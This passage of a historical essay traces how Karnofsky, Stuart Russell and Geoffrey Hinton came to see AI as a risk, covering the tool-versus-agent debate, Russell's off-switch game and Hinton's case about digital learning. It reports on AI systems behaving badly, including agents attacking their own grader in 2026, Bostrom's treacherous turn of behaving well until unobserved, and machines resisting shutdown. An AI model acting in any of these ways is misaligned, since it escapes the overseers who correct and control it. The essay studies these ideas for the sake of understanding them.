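The American branch began separately. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in New York in 2007. That year Karnofsky met several people who told him about Yudkowsky's views on AI. His contacts in this circle included Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, and Carl Shulman, who had played the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's games about a confined AI. In his fullest account of the period, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky calls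 them "pre-effective-altruists" because the name did not exist yet and altruism was not clearly their main interest. They mostly wrote about rationality on Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong.

From about 2010, people on LessWrong also discussed efficient charity, and many of the site's readers joined effective altruism. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% said they had heard of the movement through LessWrong, about three times as many as named Giving What We Can. The sample may not have been representative, but the gap is wide.

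People also moved between the groups, bringing ideas about AI from the older organisations into the newer ones. Nick Beckstead started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 while writing a philosophy dissertation about the far future, then worked at Bostrom's institute and later at Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser went to Open Philanthropy after running the Singularity Institute.

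### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 he explained why at length on LessWrong.

The institute hoped to work out a theory of "Friendliness", meaning a way to give a superintelligent machine goals that match human ones, before anyone built such a machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked a formal argument that the institute's machine was safe, the chance of catastrophe would be above 90% once the institute switched it on. The argument might contain an error, or it might correctly prove something other than safety. The machine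 might also have good goals but a faulty picture of the world. He thought that complex plans usually fail without trial and error, and that this one amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool and contrasted with an agent. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to a person and explains it. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. A tool wouldn't have a goal that could be served by deceiving its user. Nearly all existing software could run this way, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to do the same, and he accused the institute of encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind. Some of the institute's supporters replied that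 developers would race to build agents to gain power. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness.

He also objected that the institute's scenario needed a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine that surpassed people at everything. If powerful specialised programs came first, they might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

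Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. It published little, its staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational but had no achievements to match, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. It also lacked impressive endorsements. In a published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had offered him one from Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer. Tallinn quoted Looks telling other developers at a conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right", but this single remark didn't satisfy Karnofsky.

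Many supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument, as did Yudkowsky, and called it "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's term for being persuaded to hand over money by the promise of a vast but very unlikely payoff.

Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky's point about trial and error has held up fairly well, since companies have built and tested a long series of weaker systems instead of relying entirely on one proof. His expectation about tools has not held up, because the systems that attacked their own grader in 2026 were agents.

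### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Much of it was familiar to anyone who had read I. J. Good, Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but Bostrom put the pieces in order and worked on the weak joints. One of these was Good's step from machines that design better machines to an intelligence explosion. Bostrom framed it as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

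The formula sets a system's rate of improvement equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement. Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows with its intelligence, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so people can't use the formula to predict a date, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about.

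Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. Good conduct in tests is therefore limited evidence of good goals, which is a serious problem for Karnofsky's preference for experiment. In answer to Karnofsky's argument about tools, Bostrom said that a program that searches hard enough for a high-scoring plan may find one that harms people in ways its users fail to notice, even if the program never acts on its own.

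Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest fund, did not pay for this work. Bostrom's institute began in 2005 within an Oxford school endowed by James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, and Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area only two years after the book appeared. But Bostrom was familiar with the movement, because some of its founders were his colleagues.

The book reached people well outside that circle. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog, months before the two helped found OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky got the impression from friends in machine learning that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. This suggests that the field had largely forgotten, or never absorbed, Norbert Wiener's version of the argument.

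### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts ignored the Singularity Institute, they must have strong reasons. He thought one of those reasons was probably the difference between tools and agents.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. They told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it. He heard no concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 GiveWell began a brief investigation and spoke to a few AI researchers. By June Karnofsky was writing that his best guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

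The reception of *Superintelligence* influenced him most. He had skimmed it before publication, found its message close to what the Singularity Institute had been saying with little success, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But it drew praise, he found the criticisms he read weak, and no researcher he came across used his argument about tools. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Reports from the meeting convinced him that the strong hidden objections he had imagined did not exist, though he did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom.

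Machine-learning researchers therefore helped change his mind, though few told him they were worried. He was persuaded mainly by their failure to produce a rebuttal. That is weaker evidence than agreement would have been, because busy people often don't answer arguments they think aren't worth their time. Their research also influenced him more directly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, made agents look easier to build than tools, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it harder to see how a program reached its answers.

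Karnofsky lists other influences too. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had become better run, and Shulman's reasoning had impressed him. He shared a house with Beckstead, and he admits that his changing social circle played a part, which he calls relatively minor. The case for protecting future generations seems to have mattered less. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he insists that the right concern is global catastrophes in general, with no sharp line around existential ones.

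After Musk's large gift in early 2015, Karnofsky still had to decide whether more money would help, since the subject might no longer be neglected. That year Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants and commissioned a survey of the field. Karnofsky also changed his view of how soon transformative AI might arrive, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' personal judgement, and by Karnofsky's account his change of mind was a major factor in its decision to work on AI risk.

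Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field had taken responsibility for AI risk, and that the attention it had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists. He considered himself an effective altruist, so he may have overstated their role. But he wrote this a decade before the credit became a political liability, and he had spent years looking for experts outside effective altruism.

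### Did AI displace poverty, or was it there from the start?

Journalists have usually described effective altruism as a movement that changed direction. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) reports that longtermism had recently moved from the fringes to prominence as technology billionaires funded it. In this account, effective altruists began by funding mosquito nets, and after about 2014 Bostrom's ideas and Silicon Valley's wealth drew them towards AI.

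Gleiberman thinks this gets the history wrong. She analysed 4,836 texts that the movement and its allies had put online, and argues that AI was on the agenda from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight", while leaders talked about poverty to the public and existential risk among themselves. In 2012, for example, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members often start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Beckstead presented himself to the press as a campaigner against poverty while he wrote about the far future. Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to run a fundraising group, said in 2018 that the group gave priority to long-term causes but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

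The documents show that several founders cared about existential risk early on, but they are less convincing as evidence of a plan. Gleiberman interviewed nobody because she expected guarded answers. She also treats the views of leaders and funders as the movement's true position, and so gives little weight to ordinary members' commitment to fighting poverty. Karnofsky fits her account poorly too, since he spent the movement's formative years publicly advising donors not to give to the main AI charity.

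The movement's surveys show which causes its members favored. In 2014, when people could choose several causes, 579 respondents backed poverty and 332 backed AI risk. Poverty was still clearly ahead in 2015, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* found that by 2017 members were becoming more favorable to AI and less favorable to poverty. Poverty was still the most popular single cause in 2018, ahead even of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks combined, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 Cause Selection*. But when respondents to the 2019 survey had to choose one broad area, 40.8% chose the long-term future and existential risk, the largest share for any area, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*.

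The later figures below come from the 2022 *EA Survey* and a smaller follow-up in 2023–24, reported by Pedersen and Moss and by Elsey and Moss. The questions differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Survey | Measure | AI or long-term causes | Poverty or other near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all | Gave a cause in this group their highest rating (some did so for both) | 63.6% | 46.8% |
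| 2022, highly engaged | Gave only this group their highest rating | 47% | 13% |
| 2022, less engaged | Gave only this group their highest rating | 26% | 31% |
| 2023–24 | Average share of resources they would allocate | 23.2% to AI, 16.0% to other existential risks | 29.7% to global health and development |
| 2024 | Called it the top priority | 35% for AI | 30% for global health and poverty |

Members' priorities did change, as the journalists say, although poverty remained one of them. The most involved members are the ones who prioritise AI risk, which gives Gleiberman some support. It doesn't show that leaders steered them there, because concern about AI may itself lead people to get more involved. Someone who cares mainly about malaria can give to a charity that GiveWell recommends and never attend a meeting, while someone worried about AI may want a job in the field and the contacts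 that lead to one.

The average ratings can also change without anyone changing their mind. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* cautions that members who prioritised poverty may have dropped out while others who prioritised the long term joined. The number of people rating the causes also fell, from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024.

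## How did Stuart Russell come to his view?

Holden Karnofsky spent years waiting for an AI expert to explain what was wrong with the Singularity Institute's argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was as well qualified to do that as anyone, but he ended up making much the same argument himself. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. They revised it three times between 1994 and 2020, so readers can check how his views changed without relying on his memory. Some fifteen years before effective altruism began, he was already asking in print what would happen if AI succeeded. He became convinced of the danger in about 2013, before the movement's largest fund helped to found his research centre in 2016. But some of the arguments he took up came from the same people who had influenced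 effective altruists.

### Four editions of a textbook

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes his younger self as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist". He wrote a chess program at school in 1975 and found the challenge of creating intelligence irresistible. He knew the science-fiction stories about machines out of control but gave the problem little thought.

The textbook's first edition came out in late 1994, and its final section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" The question echoes David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they won their argument. Russell thought AI researchers were just as unprepared for success. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that the section was "a little equivocal" about whether people would lose control or enjoy a golden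 age, and that he and his co-author had tried to be optimistic. One passage, which he later reproduced in his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, mentioned futurists who thought that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created something more intelligent. The passage ended, "Something to think about, anyway." By his own account, Russell did not yet understand well why people would fail to control such machines. So although he asked the question early, the first edition doesn't show that he was alarmed.

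The second edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2003) listed six risks that seemed special to AI in a chapter called *Philosophical Foundations*. The last was that AI's success "might mean the end of the human race". They also wrote that if AI was likely to do more harm than good, researchers would have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. So the leading AI textbook named extinction as a possible result of AI six years before effective altruism had an organisation. But listing a risk doesn't mean they expected it, and the list also included milder risks, such as people having too much leisure time.

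The third edition, which came out in 2009, gave extinction three and a half pages, according to a 2011 LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. Russell and Norvig described three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack.
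- Its designers might give it the wrong goal. A system that had to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- It might learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious of the three, and quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion.

They also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky on designing a machine to be friendly from the start, and Steve Omohundro on how a seemingly harmless chess program could be dangerous. Russell had therefore read work from the Singularity Institute's circle by 2009, and he has always been open about it. Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that the people then worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers", and on the podcast he named Omohundro and Yudkowsky as examples. The circle also benefited from being cited, and one reader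 of the LessWrong post wrote that Yudkowsky's project had just received "a huge increase in legitimacy".

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) moved the subject from the back of the book to the first chapter. Russell and Norvig now went beyond reporting other people's fears and wrote in their own voice that the field's usual way of designing machines was "probably not the right model in the long run", although nearly all the technical material in their book still depended on it. They cited Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener as well as Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The NZ Herald reported that Russell, while working on this edition, admitted that he and Norvig had "got it all wrong".

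### What changed in 2013 and 2014

Russell dates his change of mind to about 2013. AI researchers had always defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions achieve its objectives, and had left people to supply the objectives. He realised that this works only while machines are weak. If a weak machine has the wrong objective, its designers can switch it off, correct the mistake and try again. If the machine were more intelligent than its designers, they would lose to it, as they would in a chess match against a stronger opponent.

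That August he organised a panel called "What if We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for the panel. The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had served on the AI association's sceptical panel in 2009, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Russell was thus in contact with Bostrom's colleagues three years before his own centre's founding grant, so this influence would not appear in a list of grants.

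In November 2013, Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from aliens, and argued that the invention of superintelligent AI would be the biggest. In a later version, he imagined aliens emailing the United Nations to say that they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receiving an out-of-office reply. Russell remembers Dulwich as the first time he tried out these ideas in public, but the conference slides show that he had already presented the main one to his colleagues.

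In *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell recalls a winter evening in 2014, during a sabbatical in Paris, when he was riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He says it struck him then that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience, and that a machine serving that purpose would have to remain uncertain about what people want. He was recalling this years later, and nobody else can confirm what he was thinking. But the idea has a documented technical precursor in his own research.

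In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and works out what behaviour will raise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be trying to raise. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell gives the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and seem happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. Russell had proposed the technique in 1998, and in 2000 he published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng, partly as a way to model how animals and people learn. So he had been working on how machines could learn human goals for well over a decade before he thought humanity's survival might depend on it.

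A film prompted Russell's first widely read warning. In April 2014, National Public Radio asked to interview him about *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a Berkeley AI professor. Russell hadn't seen it, so he went to a cinema, where he shrank down in his seat as activists who feared superintelligent AI shot the professor. On 19 April the *Huffington Post* published an article he had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It repeated his line about the biggest event in human history. He writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* didn't come out until that July, so it could not have converted him.

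### Why a fixed objective is dangerous

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that people define the objectives "and the machine does the rest". He objects that nobody can write down everything they care about.

People don't have to spell out everything they care about when they give each other instructions, because they share a background of common sense. Russell explains in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* that when a passenger asks a taxi driver to go to the airport, neither of them thinks that arriving is all that matters, or that running over pedestrians is acceptable if it saves time. A machine whose whole objective is to reach the airport has no such limits. It would also treat anything missing from its objective as worthless, so it might push the missing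 thing to an extreme for a tiny gain elsewhere. In one of Russell's examples, a machine managing the climate has a long list of human concerns, including sea level and rainfall, but the list omits the colour of the sky. The machine would turn the sky orange if that improved its results on the list even slightly.

People could switch the machine off and correct such a mistake if it let them, but a machine that is sure of its objective has the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. Russell argues that telling the machine not to disable its switch wouldn't help much, because it could obey the rule and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas.

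Russell also rejects Karnofsky's old suggestion that developers could stay safe by building tools instead of agents. He said on the podcast that narrow tools can lead to general methods. For example, Yann LeCun's work on reading cheques produced a kind of neural network that researchers later used to recognise objects and speech. And some tools have to be agents, such as a household robot, which has to do the cleaning itself rather than just give advice.

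Russell proposes building machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would ask permission before doing something drastic. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

### The off-switch game

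Russell illustrates the last point with a robot called Robbie, which is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she will like the hotel at that price. It considers every value from −40 (she hates it) to +60 (she loves it) equally likely, so booking the hotel is worth +10 on average. Dropping the matter is worth 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet decide whether to switch it off. She knows her own preferences, so she will stop Robbie if the value is negative (a 40% chance) and otherwise let it go ahead. When she lets it go ahead, the value is between 0 and +60, with an average of +30.

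The last column below repeats the calculation for a hotel that Harriet is more likely to dislike.

| Robbie's choice | Expected value if the range is −40 to +60 | Expected value if the range is −60 to +40 |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel now | +10 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and let Harriet decide | 40% × 0 + 60% × 30 = +18 | 60% × 0 + 40% × 20 = +8 |

Waiting is best in both cases, because Harriet turns every negative outcome into a zero and leaves the positive ones alone. If U is the value of the plan, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either 0 or the average of U. Robbie gains nothing by leaving Harriet in control if it is certain of the plan's value. If it knows that the hotel is worth exactly +10, asking her also yields +10. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with three Berkeley colleagues, proves a general version of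 the result, provided that the human is "not too irrational".

That condition matters. Asking Harriet is worth 8 more than booking at once, so if interrupting her did more than 8 worth of harm, Robbie would book without asking. If interrupting her did no harm but she chose wrongly in some fraction p of cases, whatever the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth 18 − 26p. That is less than the +10 from booking at once if she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Beyond that point, a robot designed only to do what is best for Harriet does better by ignoring her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same general objection, that the robot "cannot always trust" the human to be rational. Russell accepts this and thinks it is right, since a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. But a machine could also mistakenly treat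 a competent adult's decision as if it were the child's.

Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to make a robot defer, but it does seem to be necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human with limited rationality and finds that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Russell himself raises a harder problem. Robbie becomes more certain as it learns, and it may become certain of something false. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but Robbie's designers have told it the value must lie between 25 and 75 cents. After enough observation, Robbie will be sure the answer is 25 cents. It will then act like the old kind of machine, with a fixed and slightly wrong objective and no reason to ask. Russell's remedy is never to rule out any preference a person might have, including ones nobody has thought of. In 2019 he knew of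 no working machine that did this.

The argument also assumes that a machine has an identifiable purpose. Russell doubts that this is true even of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. Its designers trained it to win, but once it calculates that it is losing, it plays more or less at random. He concluded that reasoning about a robot with a given purpose can provide intuitions, but not theorems about real machines. This also applies to today's systems, whose objectives come out of training and are hard to identify. The off-switch game explains why certainty would be dangerous, but engineers can't use it to find out what a particular system is certain about.

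### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found the year before, held its conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. It brought together people who had mostly written about one another from a distance. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, attended, as did the three founders of DeepMind and several members of the 2009 panel, including its co-chair Bart Selman.

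Russell drafted the open letter that the institute published that month and was the first to sign it. It called for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said that they "must do what we want them to do". According to Quanta Magazine, thousands of people signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The letter did not mention extinction, and someone who cared only about reliable software could have signed it. It is good evidence that safety had become a respectable subject, but we can learn little from it about how many signatories shared Russell's fears.

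Elon Musk, one of the signatories, gave the institute $10 million for research. In July 2015 the institute awarded roughly $7 million to 37 projects, including Russell's own work on value alignment. Most of the money came from Musk, but Open Philanthropy also contributed. Russell may therefore have received some of effective altruism's money that year, two years after he changed his mind.

Between the letter and the awards, Russell told Quanta Magazine that he found value alignment the most convincing argument for concern. He said a system might be extremely good at pursuing an objective that "isn't quite right", illustrated this with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and cited *Superintelligence*. The third edition of his textbook had already made the point about wrong objectives in 2009, with the machine that ends suffering by killing everyone, so the interview doesn't prove that he got his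 worry from Bostrom. He had probably met the idea through Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whom he cited in the textbook, as well as through older writers. In *Defining Intelligence* he credits Turing, Good and Marvin Minsky, and says that he finds Wiener's 1960 paper "quite inspiring".

Russell was also giving public talks on the subject. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a lecture hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in which he discussed value alignment and ways to contain an AI system. By then he was a regular guest of organisations devoted to existential risk and was presenting his own technical proposal to them.

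### The Berkeley centre

The movement's large grant came the following year, when Open Philanthropy awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Russell as its leader. The centre announced the award on 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that an academic centre could help to establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on it. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called the award Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field so far, and Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described it as the centre's primary funding. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 with a further $11,955,246, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley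 — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

By August 2016 Russell had published three editions of his textbook, the conference slides, the article with Hawking and the open letter. He had been worried for about three years and had settled on his main idea for a solution, so the grant went to a researcher who already held the view its donors hoped others would adopt. The off-switch paper appeared less than three months after the grant, too soon for the money to explain its ideas. The book *Human Compatible* and most of the centre's research came later, and the funding helped Russell hire researchers and train students. The grant gave him an EA tie, but only of the weakest grade.

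It is harder to say how much Russell owed to the people around the movement. He might have reached his view from Wiener and Good alone, whose work had been in print for decades. But he had been in the field for a long time before he took up the argument, and the writers pressing it by then included Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The textbooks are good evidence that effective altruism did not give him the idea, and fairly good evidence that the older circle which influenced effective altruism also influenced him.

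### Colleagues, and his later warnings

Few of Russell's colleagues agreed with him at first, and he thought their reasons were poor. In *Defining Intelligence* he wonders whether he is the one making a mistake, but says that the arguments for ignoring the problem "fail in such straightforward ways" that they seem defensive. He complained that distinguished researchers, in a report for a long-running Stanford study, had denied that human-level AI was even possible. He said that if this was the field's official position, "they should all just resign".

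Russell's favourite comparison is with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say that something will never happen, but a weaker reason to expect that it will, because experts have also been right to dismiss things and people seldom retell those stories. Russell did not think AI would advance overnight, because he believed it still needed several breakthroughs.

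Russell has since become more alarmed. Henshall reported in a 2023 *Time* profile that rapid advances had made Russell think general-purpose AI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. He had signed the open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and was encouraged that governments had started to listen. His alarm grew while the movement was funding his centre, so the dates alone don't rule out some influence from its money or company. But the advances he points to are real, and they also alarmed many researchers who had no such funding.

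In October 2025 Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He called this simply a demand for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The 1994 textbook had presented loss of control as one possibility alongside a golden age, but by June 2026 he was warning that humanity was already losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of humanity's extinction", 2026).

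## How did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other deep-learning researchers reach their views?

Stuart Russell became convinced of the danger in about 2013, by thinking about objectives. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, changed their minds a decade later. Bengio did so mainly because language models had become far better than he expected. They surprised Hinton too, but he puts more weight on how easily digital machines can share what they learn. Both already knew the argument for danger. Hinton had talked about it with Nick Bostrom in 2015, and at about the same time Bengio was arguing about it with one of his students. A few other researchers, such as Shane Legg, worried long before machines could hold a conversation. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and remained unconvinced.

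### What Hinton thought before 2023

Hinton worked on neural networks for decades when most researchers thought them mildly interesting at best. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, reports that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that somebody thought the technology promising, and it didn't bother him that the neural network in the film destroys the world. He expected the work to succeed perhaps a century later, after his death. In 2013 he sold a three-person company to Google for $44 million and went to work there.

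The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, ends with a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton gave the keynote. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

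In 2015 a reporter recorded that Hinton doubted people could control a machine smarter than themselves, but thought nobody would have to try for at least 55 years. This is the best single piece of evidence about Hinton, because it dates from eight years before he became famous for his warnings and can't have been coloured by hindsight. It shows that his change of mind in 2023 was mostly about when such machines would arrive.

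### Why he changed his mind

Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, in remarks that Fortune (2023) repeated. Part of the reason was what language models could do. According to Rothman, Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. He had once answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron". When he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, it first said the line meant that Fox News was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the joke was that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton rejects the view that such a system is only a glorified autocomplete. He argues that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what people are saying.

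Hinton was also struck by how much knowledge these systems held for their size. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said they have far fewer connections than a human brain but know a thousand times as much as a person.

The reason he has stressed most came from hardware. In early 2023 he was looking for ways to make AI use less energy, and was considering analog computers, which are thrifty but slightly different from one another, as brains are. The comparison made him see an advantage in ordinary digital machines that he thought he had underrated:

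1. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units.
2. The same weights work identically on any suitable digital computer, so engineers can run thousands of copies of one network and give each copy different data.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to absorb its own data. The copies then average their changes, and all of them have learned from all of the data.
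4. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. As Hinton put it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, knowing the connection strengths in someone else's brain would do him no good. He has to learn from them through language, which is slow.

Bengio, who took up this argument, puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, dictating a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take a person about 13,000 years. The difference is enormous, even though the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since one good sentence can convey an idea that takes many weights to store in a network.

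At MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel* that autumn, Hinton called this realisation "an epiphany". He said that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, and that he no longer really believed this. In the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

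Hinton's epiphany can't have come from learning a new fact. Engineers had been training networks across many machines for years, and he had discussed the point in a 2022 paper. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he calls a digital network's knowledge "immortal" because it "does not die when the hardware dies". Evidently this did not frighten him then. It probably began to when he saw from language models how much a digital network could learn.

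The argument about copies also explains only how machines might come to know more than people, and knowing more would not by itself make them dangerous. To explain why machines might take over, Hinton uses essentially the argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008, that getting more control helps with nearly any goal. Hinton has never claimed to be the first to see this, and in the WNYC interview he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks".

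He has told much the same story ever since, including in a later interview that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* excerpts. That doesn't confirm it, since people who often retell a story tend to settle on one version, but some remarks he made before he resigned help support it. In March 2023, when he still worked at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

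Hinton has no known tie to effective altruism from before he changed his mind. His first contact with an existential-risk organisation in 2023 seems to have been a Cambridge lecture on 25 May that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to host (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). By then he had left Google and given his warnings to the press. The New Statesman reported that he ended the lecture by admitting, "I still can't take this seriously, emotionally."

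He has since become more impressed by AI. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his delight that an AI had that morning proved a theorem of Paul Erdős's using methods from a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. He expects language models to improve as AlphaGo did once it began to generate its own training data. He thinks a model could reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them, and then learn from the contradiction.

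### A student in Bengio's laboratory

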